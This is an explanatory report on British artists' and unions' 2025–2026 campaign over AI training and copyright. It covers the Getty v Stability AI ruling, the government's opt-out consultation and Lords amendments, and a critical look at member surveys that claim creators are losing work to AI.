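# Artists and activists organising against AI over copyright and jobs in 2026

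## What the dispute is about and how campaigners can press Parliament

Generative AI systems produce text, images, music, speech or video. Developers train them by adjusting a model's numerical settings using copies of very large collections of existing works. In 2026 writers, performers, musicians, illustrators, photographers and journalists in Britain campaigned against the way AI companies obtain those copies, and against the loss of work to the resulting systems.

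Artists and activists complained that AI companies copy creative work for training without permission or payment, and that the resulting systems produce pictures, articles and recordings that compete with the people who made that work for commissions. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains a version of both complaints. It states as fact that models are frequently trained on billions of copyright works, and more cautiously that the outputs "may compete with the very creators they learn from".

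A remedy for AI companies' copying of artists' work might not protect artists from competition with AI. If every AI company paid for every picture it used, an illustrator would receive a fee but could still lose next year's book covers to AI. Campaigners who speak of "theft" mostly mean the unpaid copying, and they turn to copyright law to challenge it. How much that law helps them depends on what happens to a work and in which country.

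### One picture, from website to imitation

An illustrator in Britain who draws a fox has copyright from the moment she draws it, without registering anything, and she keeps it when she publishes the picture in her online portfolio. For a limited period, only she or someone with her permission may copy the picture.

She usually can't see the next steps, but the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) made some of them public. Getty Images, one of the world's largest picture libraries, had sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The process began with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a crawler collects by following links. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, filtered that archive for images and made a list of 5.85 billion entries, each pairing an image's web address with its caption. If our illustrator's fox was on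 the list, only its address and caption were there. A crawler that copies a picture in Britain needs the owner's permission or a legal exception, but the list is harder to sue over because it contains no pictures.

According to Stability, training involved downloading the images from the listed addresses, storing them on rented Amazon servers and making further temporary copies in the memory of the training chips. British law counts electronic storage as copying, even if the copy lasts only a moment. Each of these acts would therefore need the illustrator's agreement if done in Britain, unless an exception applied.

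Britain has a narrow text and data mining exception, a rule that lets others copy works for computer analysis without the rightsholder's permission, in section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*. Someone who already has lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research and the copy carries an acknowledgement where practicable. The researcher may not pass the copy on or use it for anything else without the owner's permission. Contract terms cannot override the exception. It covers a university linguist counting verbs in novels, but does not seem to cover a company building a product for sale.

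British law has no explicit exception for commercial text and data mining, as the music trade news site Complete Music Update noted, but many technology companies argue that an exception already covers training or ought to. The government's March report did not address whether and how training on copyright works infringes copyright, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Getty's case could have settled the question, but it produced no ruling on it. Based on the Act's wording, rightsholders appear to have the stronger argument when a company trains commercially inside Britain.

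The reason was that British copyright law governs copying in Britain, and Stability had always maintained that the training took place on computers abroad. Getty acknowledged that it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom and dropped that part of its claim. The wider campaign faces the same difficulty. The UK Government expected most training to happen wherever the law is most permissive, and named the United States, the European Union and Japan as places where training on publicly available works without a licence is lawful, or arguably lawful, under certain conditions. Even under a stricter British rule on copying, a company could therefore copy the illustrator's fox in another country and sell the resulting system in Britain.

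Getty tried to close that gap by arguing that the model itself was an "infringing copy". British law also restricts the import and distribution of infringing copies, which can include an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have been an infringement. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that intangible software could be such an article. But she held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy, and that Stable Diffusion never had. Training had changed the model's numerical settings, but those settings did not store the pictures. She contrasted this with an older case about a memory chip, which was an infringing copy while it briefly held a copy.

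That holding may be overturned. Tobitt (2025) reported in the trade publication *Press Gazette* in December 2025 that Getty had permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and the appeal was still under way in July 2026. Smith also found that people in Britain who downloaded Stable Diffusion were importing it, but that those who used it through a website were not, because the model stayed on servers abroad. Under that finding, even if Getty won its appeal completely, a company could keep its model overseas and sell access to it in Britain without importing anything.

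The last issue is imitation, when someone asks for a fox in the illustrator's style and receives one in seconds. If the result reproduces a substantial part of her actual drawing, she may have a claim, though she would still have to establish whether the person who typed the request or the company that runs the system is responsible. Getty also made a claim about outputs, but abandoned it after Stability blocked the requests in question. If the result merely looks like something she might have drawn, she has no copyright claim. Copyright protects the particular expression in a work, but anyone may use its style, as illustrators have always done with each other's work.

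Many creators find this the hardest part to accept. The London Freelance Branch's *ʻNo means no’* is an account of a meeting that the branch, part of the National Union of Journalists (NUJ), held in the House of Commons on 8 June 2026. Isabelle Doran, chief executive of the Association of Photographers, described there what happens when someone enters the word "tiger" and the name of her association's president, a well-known photographer of animals. She said that nobody could now tell the result from his real work, for which bringing a tiger into a studio setting costs about £10,000. This was a campaigner's illustration and no controlled test, but it shows where the law stops. The photographer could perhaps object to the copying of his pictures for training. He could not object to a new tiger merely because it was in his style. (An imitation of a person's own voice or face, a digital replica,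 is a different matter again, and largely outside copyright.)

### Creators and rightsholders

So far the illustrator has been both the creator, who makes the work, and the rightsholder, who owns its copyright. The rightsholder may instead be a publisher, a record label or a studio. An employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff make in the course of their jobs. Freelancers own the copyright in their work until they sign it away, which many clients ask them to do.

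A newspaper publisher might sell an AI company access to its archive and pay its freelances nothing from the fee. The publisher can sell the staff articles, but it may not have the right to sell the freelance ones, depending on what each writer signed. Laura Davison, the NUJ's general secretary, told the June meeting that large news platforms had already struck such deals, with little openness about the terms, over archives they do not solely own. A freelance in that position has much the same grievance against the publisher as the publisher had against the AI company before it was paid.

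Publishers and freelances could both sign a letter demanding that AI companies take out licences, but they want different things from licensing. Publishers want a market to sell into and have reason to keep their prices confidential. Freelances want to know what the publisher sold and to have a share of the proceeds, or the chance to refuse. Campaigners' favourite rule is an opt-in, under which nobody may use a work until its rightsholder has agreed, but this protects freelances only if they have kept their rights. Davison asked for a version that individuals could revoke. John Hendy, a Labour peer and employment lawyer, said that where a client sets the terms alone, freelances either consent or get no work.

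Getty presented itself in court as a defender of photographers, but it also launched its own image generator in 2023. Getty says more than 50,000 photographers and other contributors are likely to own the copyright in material they license to it exclusively. It trained the generator on its licensed library, which addresses the complaint about unlicensed copying, but the generator can still compete with the people who supplied the pictures.

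In June 2026 Getty announced a deal that lets OpenAI show its images in ChatGPT's search results but not train on them. Gould (2026), of the Institute of Art and Law, observed in *Why is the world’s largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* that such agreements have mostly benefited multi-million-dollar businesses. Gould contrasted them with surveys by the Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS), which found that 96 per cent of visual artists had given no permission for AI training and that nearly two-thirds did not know whether anyone had used their work for it. The surveys are better evidence of missing consent than of how much work AI companies took, which the artists could not find out. Gould also gave the median income of visual artists as £12,500 in 2024, and few people on that income can pay a lawyer to negotiate with OpenAI.

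### Who campaigns

Several kinds of organisation act for creators and rightsholders, and they have different powers.

- Unions, such as the NUJ and the actors' union Equity, negotiate collective agreements, which are contracts on pay and conditions for all the workers they cover.
- Professional associations, such as the Association of Photographers and the Association of Illustrators, represent and advise people in one line of work, many of them self-employed.
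- Collecting societies, such as DACS and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, collect fees for the use of works and pass them on; some offer collective licensing, in which one body grants licences for many rightsholders at once.
- Trade bodies speak for companies, among them publishers and record labels and, on the other side of this dispute, technology firms.
- Protest groups organise demonstrations and are generally open to anyone who shares their aim.

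Doran is a vice chair of the Creators' Rights Alliance, a coalition of creators' bodies whose members can't all use the same tactics. Doran told the June meeting that if photographers collectively refused a job, other freelances who needed the money would take it. Hendy replied that Equity's actors are freelances too and have collective agreements. He is right that self-employment alone doesn't rule out such agreements, but the risk of being replaced is a real obstacle in a trade where clients hire one person at a time.

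### Routes into Parliament

A union can win terms from an employer without a new law, but campaigners need legislation to place a duty on every AI company that sells in Britain. The government largely controls what Parliament has time to pass, so campaigners have looked for ways around that control.

Campaigners' most forceful way to press Parliament is through an amendment in the House of Lords. A bill normally becomes law only when both Houses have agreed the same text. The government usually has a majority in the House of Commons but not in the Lords, so a well-organised group of peers can add a clause that ministers oppose. The bill then returns to the Commons, where MPs can accept the clause, remove it or replace it with their own wording. If they remove it, peers can insist on it or send back a new version, and the bill may go back and forth several times, which is known as "ping-pong".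 Peers usually give way in the end because only the Commons is elected, but by then they have gained publicity and sometimes a concession.

Baroness Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords as an independent, led an attempt to add protections for creators to the bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Her amendments failed, but the Act required ministers to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. The report was due within nine months of 19 June 2025, the day the Act passed (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*).

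An amendment must also fit the subject of a bill already before Parliament. The Labour MP John McDonnell, who hosted the June meeting, was therefore interested in a possible second employment rights bill, which he thought might include some of the unions' principles on AI.

Select committees, which are cross-party groups of MPs or peers, work more slowly. They choose a subject, invite written evidence, question witnesses in public and publish recommendations. The government is expected to reply, usually within two months, but does not have to follow the recommendations. Committees appeal to campaigners because they create a public record that ministers have to answer. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee held an inquiry into AI and copyright, and the government promised to consider the findings carefully.

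MPs and peers from different parties form all-party groups around a shared interest, often with an outside organisation doing the administrative work. These groups have no formal powers, but they can arrange meetings, brief colleagues and find members willing to put down a question or an amendment. The NUJ has its own parliamentary group, with McDonnell as secretary, and its members had been attending debates on AI for a year or two. Some of these were in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs can question a minister but cannot change the law. In June, McDonnell said, "We're not getting very far in terms of firm legislative commitments."

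Petitions are the only route directly open to the public. Any British citizen or UK resident can start one on Parliament's website, where it stays open for six months. The government replies in writing to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures. At 100,000, a committee of MPs considers the petition for debate. A debate is likely but not guaranteed, and it would not bind anyone. Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which opened on 29 April 2026, asked for a law requiring AI companies to disclose the copyright works they train on. It passed 10,000 signatures in August, and the government replied on 27 August, pointing to a review it had announced in March.

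## How the opt-out proposal united the creative industries, December 2024 to December 2025

Phelan's petition revived a demand that the House of Lords had backed in 2025. Peers took it up because ministers had proposed, in a consultation that opened on 17 December 2024, to let AI companies train on copyright works unless the rightsholder objected. Publishers, record labels and freelance illustrators, who disagree about much else, all opposed the proposal.

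The creative industries had beaten a similar plan before. After a consultation in 2021, the previous government decided to allow text and data mining for any commercial purpose, with no way for rightsholders to refuse, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024). It dropped the plan after the industries lobbied intensely against it, according to *UK government launches consultation on AI and copyright*, by the law firm Reed Smith. The new Labour government hoped an opt-out would make an exception acceptable.

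### Four options and 11,520 responses

The consultation ran for ten weeks, until 25 February 2025. In the UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), ministers argued that, as things stood, creators could not find out which of their works AI companies had used or get paid for them, and that the companies did not know what they could lawfully copy. Ministers put forward four options and said which they preferred.

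Under that preferred option, a company could copy any work it had lawful access to, for any purpose, unless the rightsholder had reserved their rights in a form that software could read. Lawful access included anything openly published on the web. A company could therefore copy our illustrator's fox in Britain and owe her nothing unless she had made a valid reservation, in which case it would need a licence. The European Union has had a similar rule since 2019.

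The proposal included safeguards that opponents left out of their slogans. Ministers said they would not introduce the exception without measures to make developers more open about their training material and to make opting out easy. But they also admitted that the existing opt-out tools, on which the exception depended, had "significant technical limitations", and that it was unclear whether the European rule had led to more licensing.

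The UK Government later published two counts of the responses. Its *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) covers the roughly 10,110 people and organisations that used the online survey. For its March 2026 report, the government also tried to record the preferences in 1,410 emails.

| Option | Ministers' view in 2024 | Online responses | Online and email |
|---|---|---|---|
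| No change to the law | Prolongs the uncertainty | 7% | 10% |
| Licences required in all cases | Gives rightsholders control but drives AI development away | 88% | 81% |
| Broad exception, no opt-out | Helps developers but leaves rightsholders without control or payment | 0.5% | Lowest of the four |
| Exception with an opt-out | Preferred, as a balance between the two sides | 3% | 3% |

These figures are no guide to public opinion. Anyone could respond, most responses reflected the views of the creative industries, and more than 3,000 followed templates that interested organisations had circulated. (About 80 officials reviewed the responses, because the government had promised that humans would read every one without help from AI.)

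Licensing in all cases drew a large vote, but most of its supporters thought the law already required licences and mainly wanted help enforcing it, above all through disclosure by developers. About nine in ten respondents chose either this option or no change, neither of which contained a new exception.

### The case for an exception, and the creators' replies

AI developers' first concern was legal risk. Training may involve billions of acts of copying, and a company that does it in Britain can't be sure how a court would treat them. OpenAI told the consultation that it could invest in the United States because American law has exceptions that protect AI development, including fair use. Courts apply the fair use defence case by case, weighing factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. OpenAI said a straightforward British rule would give companies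 the certainty they needed "before investing billions of pounds". Anthropic also favoured the broad exception, and said it would improve AI safety, reduce bias and help competition.

Creators replied that the law was already clear, because a company that wants to copy a work can ask for a licence. The Society of Authors said the consultation itself was creating uncertainty and harming the licensing market. UK Music, which represents the music industry, predicted the opt-out would cost its members millions in potential licensing revenue.

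Both sides overstated how clear the law was. Some developers rely on a British exception for temporary copies, such as those a web browser makes to display a page. The copy must be transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technical process and have no independent economic significance. A stored collection of training pictures doesn't fit that description well, but no British court has ruled on this. American law was also unsettled. By March 2026 claimants had reportedly brought more than 70 copyright cases there, most of them involving fair use. Some British rightsholders said they would prefer fair use to the European opt-out, because they expected American courts to interpret fair use narrowly.

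Campaigners found it harder to answer the argument that a strict British rule would only move the copying elsewhere. The UK Government said that leading developers already trained their models abroad, and that small British firms that could not were at a disadvantage. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, said that developers would train on British material whether or not rightsholders opted out, and that "the only difference will be the UK will not see the economic upside".

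The Publishers Association argued that anyone who offers a model in Britain infringes copyright if the developer trained it abroad on works that British law protects. Other rightsholders wanted a regulation making compliance with British copyright law a condition of selling a model in Britain. Technology firms warned that some developers would then keep their models out of the country, and ministers took the warning seriously.

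There was little evidence that an exception would bring much training to Britain. The UK Government concluded that an opt-out exception might not decide where many companies trained, because they also consider energy costs, computing capacity and other countries' laws. Since companies can easily train abroad, a British rule on copying probably would not earn British artists much money. But companies' ability to train abroad is a poor reason to weaken the rule, because those content to train in America would have little cause to move.

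Supporters of an exception also compared training to reading. Anyone may read a newspaper and use the facts in it, because copyright does not protect facts. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, argued in *Rebooting Copyright* (2025) that a commercial model learning from open web pages is much like a professional who profits from having read them. Google described its models as networks of "learned relationships" between pieces of text rather than databases. The BioIndustry Association, which represents life-science companies, said the right to analyse lawfully acquired information should be the same for a machine as for a person.

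In reply, UK Music said that consent "must be obtained, never assumed". Rightsholders also questioned whether models only learn from works or also copy them. The Publishers Association pointed to evidence that one model could reproduce passages from a Harry Potter novel word for word. Developers call this memorisation and generally try to prevent it, but it can happen when a model is trained on the same material many times.

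The comparison with reading accurately describes what copyright protects. It is a weaker argument for an exception, because a developer needs to copy the book and a human reader usually doesn't. One reader also can't produce thousands of competing pictures in an afternoon. That difference in scale was the creators' real objection, which concerns competition more than copying.

Small AI companies had a more sympathetic case. A large developer can pay for licences or train abroad, and the Startup Coalition said that any option except the broad exception would entrench the advantage of the "tech giants". Publishers answered that licences were available. The Independent Publishers Guild reported that 39 per cent of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in active discussions about it. The Association of Independent Music, however, said that "very few smaller AI developers" had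 approached independent labels. There seems to have been a licensing market for some kinds of work but hardly any for others.

### Why an opt-out is hard to use

The most common way to opt out was and still is a file called robots.txt, in which a website's owner lists what crawlers should not access. More than half of news publishers were already using it to block the main AI crawlers when the consultation opened. It suits newspapers because they publish most of their work on sites they control.

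It works much less well for the illustrator. She can block crawlers from her own portfolio, but her picture of a fox may also be on the publisher's website, in a bookshop's online catalogue and on a reader's blog, and she can't change the settings on any of those. The UK Government acknowledged this problem and asked respondents whether a reservation attached to one copy should also cover the others. It also noted that robots.txt applies to whole sites and cannot reserve individual works. She also couldn't use robots.txt to let a crawler list her pictures in a search engine while forbidding it to collect them for generative AI.

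Creators could also attach a notice to the image file itself, but AI developers did not consistently look for such notices. Or they could add the image to a central list, such as the "Do Not Train" registry run by the company Spawning, which can cover a work wherever a developer finds it. That would solve the problem of scattered copies if every developer had to check the list and could recognise every copy, but no law required developers to have a system for doing this.

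Rightsholders therefore said that any opt-out should cover every copy of a work and bind every developer. AI companies wanted it to apply only when and where a work was collected. OpenAI warned that if rightsholders could opt out later, each new training run would need another legal review, in "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining". That concern has some merit, but under OpenAI's preferred rule, a creator who learned about the opt-out after a crawler had visited would be too late.

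Even a perfect opt-out tool would not have helped creators who had signed away their rights. The consultation paper accepted that the decision to opt out would often belong to someone else.

Opponents of the opt-out made contradictory predictions about it. The Creators' Rights Alliance said that creators with many works would find it "impossible" to use, and that AI companies would therefore get most of what they wanted for free. Several developers thought opting out could become so easy that too little material would remain, and they asked for the broad exception instead.

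Both predictions could come true for different people. News groups and film studios have lawyers and technical staff, and would reserve their rights in everything. Many illustrators and session musicians would not get round to it or would never hear that they had to, even though they could least afford to lose income. Ministers seem to have expected this, because they described licensing for valuable collections "alongside the use of other (usually lower value) material under the exception".

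The opposition was broad partly because large rightsholders feared they would get less for their licences, while individuals feared their work would be used without anyone asking them. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios, made the individuals' argument too, saying that not all rightsholders would have the resources to protect themselves. But RELX, which publishes academic journals and also sells analytical software, thought the opt-out could work "with the right safeguards". Adobe, whose customers include many of the artists who objected, was also sympathetic to the compromise.

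### Doubts from libraries, researchers and digital-rights writers

Some critics with no AI product to sell also disliked the campaigners' preferred remedy. The Libraries and Archives Copyright Alliance wanted Parliament to widen the existing research exception, because modern research often involves partnerships between public bodies and companies. Knowledge Rights 21, which campaigns for access to research, opposed opt-outs that would make people "relicense access to content they already have lawful access to". On this view, a university library that pays for a journal should not have to pay again when a researcher analyses it with software.

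Emily Hudson of Oxford and James Parish of King's College London suggested meeting this concern by directing any reform towards the advancement of knowledge and away from "look-alike essays" and images. Such an exception could let a scientist mine papers for drug research while still requiring a company building a song generator to get licences. That would answer much of the creators' objection about competition. Some broadcasters and other content distributors supported some flexibility for uses that do not compete with them.

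Digital-rights writers doubt whether stronger copyright raises artists' incomes. Rebecca Giblin and Cory Doctorow argued in *Chokepoint Capitalism* (2022) that when a few large companies control access to audiences, they can make artists hand over any new right as a condition of getting work. By that reasoning, requiring AI companies to license works for training would pay record labels and publishers first, and artists would receive only what their contracts allowed.

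Licence fees look unlikely to provide a living for most individual creators, and the Creators' Rights Alliance came close to conceding this. It told the consultation that few licensing deals had benefited individual creators and that any payments would be very small. It still wanted permission to be the rule. Permission also matters to some artists because they don't want their work in a training set.

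Academics at Bournemouth University proposed a levy instead. AI companies could train on anything they had lawfully obtained and would pay into a fund for creators. Depending on how it divided the money, the fund could pay people whom no AI company would approach for a licence. But creators would lose the right to refuse, and someone would have to set a fair rate, which the UK Government expected to be difficult. The government also noted that many on both sides preferred exclusive deals.

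### A silent album, identical front pages and a letter

As the consultation closed in February 2025, more than 1,000 musicians put their names to *Is This What We Want?*, an album with no music on it. Its twelve tracks, each about four minutes long, represent the sound of empty studios and performance spaces. The one-word track titles spell out "The British Government Must Not Legalise Music Theft To Benefit AI Companies" (IPWatchdog, *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted*, 2025). Ed Newton-Rex, the composer who organised the album, had resigned from Stability AI over its view that training on copyright works was fair use.

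On the day the consultation closed, national and regional newspapers that normally compete ran the same cover, with the slogan "Make It Fair". Their publishers had a commercial interest in the outcome and, unlike most campaigners, could put their case to millions of readers. Musicians brought fame to a cause that might otherwise have looked like a dispute between two industries. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026), called the result "a well-coordinated campaign".

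The word "theft" was effective because it focused the dispute entirely on consent. It was a less exact description of the proposal, since a musician could still have refused consent if the opt-out worked. It also let campaigners postpone an awkward discussion about how labels and publishers would share any licence fees with the people who made the work.

In May more than 400 artists, including Paul McCartney and Elton John, signed a letter asking the prime minister, Keir Starmer, to support Baroness Kidron's proposed amendment to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. The campaign, which in February had been asking ministers to abandon the opt-out proposal, was now asking for a specific clause in the bill.

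### Kidron's amendment and the 2025 Act

Kidron's clause would have made AI developers disclose which copyright works they had used. It would not have required anyone to buy a licence or settled whether unlicensed training was lawful. Its supporters reasoned that a rightsholder who doesn't know about the copying can't sue over it or charge for it. The clause was easier to support than a ban on unlicensed training, since ministers had called greater transparency "a prerequisite" for their own plan.

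The Lords passed Kidron's clause on 12 May 2025 by 272 votes to 125. Ministers objected that Parliament should not legislate on one part of the problem before the government had finished considering the whole, and two days later the Commons removed the clause. MPs cited financial privilege, the principle that the elected House controls public spending, because enforcing the new duty would have cost money. By convention, peers do not insist on the same clause when MPs give that reason, so Kidron reworded hers, and peers passed new versions more than once.

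The government won because it had a large majority in the Commons and kept using it. Peers gave way in June. They could in theory have held out until the bill failed, but it also dealt with digital identity checks, the sharing of customer data and much else unrelated to artists.

What they obtained was a set of duties on ministers, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI*, described as a compromise. Section 135 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required an economic impact assessment of all four consultation options, including their effects on individuals and small businesses. Section 136 required a report with proposals on five subjects:

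- technical tools for controlling the use of works;
- the effect of copyright on developers' access to data;
- disclosure by developers;
- licensing;
- enforcement, including enforcement by a regulator.

The report also had to consider AI systems developed outside Britain. Both documents were due by 18 March 2026, and section 137 required a statement of progress before then.

Kidron had wanted AI companies to disclose what material they used, but the Act only required ministers to report on whether companies should do so. Ministers could meet their duty to make proposals by proposing more study. Still, the Act gave campaigners a date by which the government had to report, and it kept disclosure and enforcement on the agenda when ministers might have preferred to discuss only copyright exceptions.

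The progress statement appeared on 15 December 2025. Ministers had held three round-table meetings with the two industries and academics, and officials had set up four working groups with a total of more than 50 members. The UK Government said it was still considering every option. Squire Patton Boggs saw the statement as evidence of the campaign's success so far. That was a reasonable political judgement, since ministers no longer argued for the opt-out with much conviction. They dropped it as their preferred option in March 2026.

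### What creators could still claim after Getty

Ministers had said in 2024 that they could not rely on the courts to settle the law in time, or perhaps at all. The outcome of *Getty Images v Stability AI* supported that view. On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith dismissed the rest of Getty's copyright case without deciding whether unlicensed training in Britain is lawful, because Getty had dropped its claim about training.

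At a further hearing in December, reported in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith noted that Getty had pursued its claims about training and outputs to closing submissions, "at vast expense", before abandoning them. Few freelances could take a case nearly that far. Smith formally dismissed the claims, but had the order record how they ended so that nobody could later suggest the court had ruled on them.

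After losing, Getty called on governments to set stronger transparency rules so that creators could avoid costly legal battles, according to *A limited win for the AI industry* by the law firm Travers Smith. With such rules, Getty might have learned sooner what Stability had copied and where, but British law still would not have applied to training done abroad.

Smith allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", saying that reasonable lawyers could differ about it and that no court had considered it for an AI model before. Getty argues, contrary to her ruling, that a model can be an infringing copy even if it never contained a copy of a picture. If the trial court had agreed, every generative model trained on unlicensed works could have become an infringement once someone downloaded it in Britain, according to Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025). The case was due before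 the Court of Appeal in November 2026, without the training claim that Getty had abandoned. The appeal cannot settle every question about AI and copyright in the UK, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates.

After Smith's ruling, the illustrator's best claim is against a company that copies her work in Britain. The big developers mostly avoid such claims by training elsewhere, but many British start-ups take a finished model and train it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The UK Government thought these firms were less able to do this training abroad. A company also needs permission if its AI assistant copies web pages onto computers in Britain to answer a question, unless an exception applies. In either case, the illustrator would have to find out that her work had been copied, and where.

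She might also succeed against a model that has memorised her picture. Smith's decision depended on the evidence about Stable Diffusion, and another model could be different. In a case brought by the German music-rights society GEMA, a Munich court treated song lyrics produced by an OpenAI model as evidence that the model had memorised them. If the illustrator could prove that a model had memorised her fox, the model might count as an infringing copy in Britain even under Smith's reading. She would also have to show that the company importing or dealing in the model knew, or had reason to believe, that it was an infringing copy.

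If a system reproduces a substantial part of an artist's drawing, she can bring a claim without proving where the training took place. Both the user and the company providing the service may be liable. But Getty's abandoned claim about outputs suggests that a company may be able to end such a dispute by filtering users' prompts, without paying to train on the work.

Getty did win on trade marks, because some versions of Stable Diffusion had generated pictures bearing its watermarks, and Smith refused Stability permission to appeal. The ruling helps a company with a famous registered mark, but an illustrator who only signs her work would find it much harder to use.

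## The evidence that creative workers are losing work and income

Getty's case was about copying, but campaigners also say that AI is taking paid work from creators. Most of their evidence for this comes from surveys of their own members. In January 2026 the Society of Authors, the Association of Illustrators, the Association of Photographers (AOP), the Independent Society of Musicians (ISM) and Equity brought these surveys together in a report, *Brave New World? Justice for Creators in the Age of Gen AI*. Ministers had to give Parliament an economic impact assessment by 18 March, and Isabelle Doran of the AOP later told the London Freelance Branch that "we were concerned about what that report might contain".

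The surveys are good evidence that AI has replaced some paid creative work in Britain, but they don't reliably measure how much. The largest totals that campaigners have drawn from them are almost certainly too high.

### What the five organisations' surveys found

*Brave New World?* covers some 10,000 creators, according to *AI and Copyright*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. The organisations ran separate surveys at different times, often about different things, so the 10,000 did not all answer the same questions.

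- In January 2024 the Society of Authors invited its 12,500 members and other authors to reply, and 787 did, according to downthetubes' *Society of Authors survey reveals a third of translators*. Among translators, 36 per cent said they had lost commissions to AI and 43 per cent said it had reduced their earnings. The figures for illustrators were 26 and 37 per cent.
- The society also surveyed authors in 2024 and 2025 about their ability to earn, and 86 per cent said AI had already reduced it. In the same group of results, Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* reported that 72 per cent said AI had cut job opportunities and 57 per cent no longer thought their career sustainable.
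- By mid-2025, 32 per cent of illustrators in another survey had lost work to AI, at an average cost of £9,262 each, according to Doran, in *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*.
- In early 2025, 58 per cent of the photographers who answered the AOP's survey had lost commissions to AI. The average loss was £14,400.
- The ISM found that 73 per cent of musicians believed unregulated generative AI threatened their ability to earn a living, according to Complete Music Update's *UK government needs to urgently address creator concerns over AI* (2026).

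The translators' figures were two years old when *Brave New World?* repeated them. AI systems improved a great deal in that time, so the figures may now be too low.

The musicians' figure measures fear, and someone who thinks AI threatens her living may not have lost any work to it yet. The same is true of a survey by PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters. Of the more than 2,630 members who replied, 79 per cent were worried about competition from AI-generated music, five points more than in 2023, according to Harteam Moore (2026), in *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music*. Some musicians in *Brave New World?* did describe losing up to half their income, but that figure is only the worst case.

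In the five organisations' surveys, 99 per cent of creators said that AI companies had scraped their work without consent. Those who have published a lot online are probably right, but few can have checked. In the DACS surveys, nearly two-thirds of visual artists did not know whether this had happened to their work.

The 86 per cent figure for authors is the hardest to reconcile with other evidence. Clementine Collett, a researcher at Cambridge, surveyed 258 published novelists in 2025, and 39 per cent said generative AI had already reduced their income. That included income from the other work many novelists do to support their writing, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. Part of the gap may reflect real differences between kinds of writers. Collett surveyed novelists, while Anna Ganley, the Society of Authors' chief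 executive, told a Lords committee that AI had hit copywriters, translators and scriptwriters hardest.

The report that 86 per cent had lost earnings may also rest on a confusion of figures. According to the European Writers' Council, 86 per cent of respondents to the society's January 2024 survey were concerned about AI imitating their style, voice or likeness, and the same share were concerned that AI devalues human work. The match could be a coincidence. But in January 2024 only 43 per cent of translators, who seemed to be the worst affected group, had reported reduced earnings, and a rise from there to 86 per cent of all authors would be very large. For novelists at least, Collett's figure looks safer to use.

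The Independent reported in *Nearly three-quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their careers* that *Brave New World?* also warned that one in three creative jobs was at risk. This is a prediction, so it doesn't belong in a count of jobs already lost.

### Who answers, and how they know

All of these surveys relied on people choosing to reply. The Unsigned Guide advertised the ISM's two-minute survey as open to "all musicians, composers and industry members". The Association of Illustrators tells people before they begin its later survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, that it will use their answers in its campaigning. It asks illustrators to reply even if AI has not affected them, but those who have just lost a book cover commission to an image generator have more reason to do so than those who have not lost work.

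The AOP's 2026 survey shows how much this could matter. About 600 people replied, a fifth of an estimated 3,000 members, so 58 per cent is about 350 people. If nobody else in the association had lost work to AI, the true share would be 12 per cent. If everybody else had, it would be 92 per cent. The real figure is presumably well inside those limits, but the survey can't locate it. (The bias may not all run one way, because photographers who have already given up the trade have probably also left the association.)

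Even 350 photographers would be a substantial number if they are right about why they lost the work. Some of them plainly are right. Doran told a meeting in February that clients had asked some members to pitch against an AI proposal, according to London Freelance Branch's *For the future of humanity*. Others will have noticed only that a regular client stopped calling, and that client might have switched to an image generator, found a cheaper photographer or cancelled the campaign.

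Translators have better evidence of cause. Ganley said that clients now ask them to correct a machine's translation, for a lower fee, when they would once have commissioned one from scratch. A translator who gets that offer knows exactly what has changed. (Machine translation is older than ChatGPT, though, so generative AI may have sped up a change that had already started.)

### The photographers' £35,000

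The AOP has surveyed its members about lost work at least three times. In September 2024, 30 per cent of respondents said they had lost assignments to AI, according to Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years*. The figure was 58 per cent in both February 2025 and January 2026. The average loss rose from £14,400 in 2025 to £34,900 in 2026.

The share doubled in five months and then did not move for a year while the average loss more than doubled, which is odd. Perhaps the clients who had begun using AI went on to use it for bigger jobs. But different people may have answered each time, or a few very large losses may have raised the average. Photographic shoots are expensive enough to cause such losses. Doran told peers, in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), that a shoot costs between £29,000 and £100,000,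 so a photographer could lose £34,900 by losing one job.

Photographers' lost turnover is much larger than their lost income, because much of that money would have gone on production costs. Doran quoted a member who had lost a £100,000 production, of which the photography itself was about £20,000. The rest would have paid for the studio, equipment, post-production, a producer and a stylist. The producer, the stylist and the others who would have been hired lose work too.

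The Association of Photographers wrongly announced in its press release *Brave New World?* (2026) that "income is down by 142%". The average reported loss had risen by 142 per cent. Respondents' income had risen by 10 per cent over the year, as PetaPixel reported in *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026).

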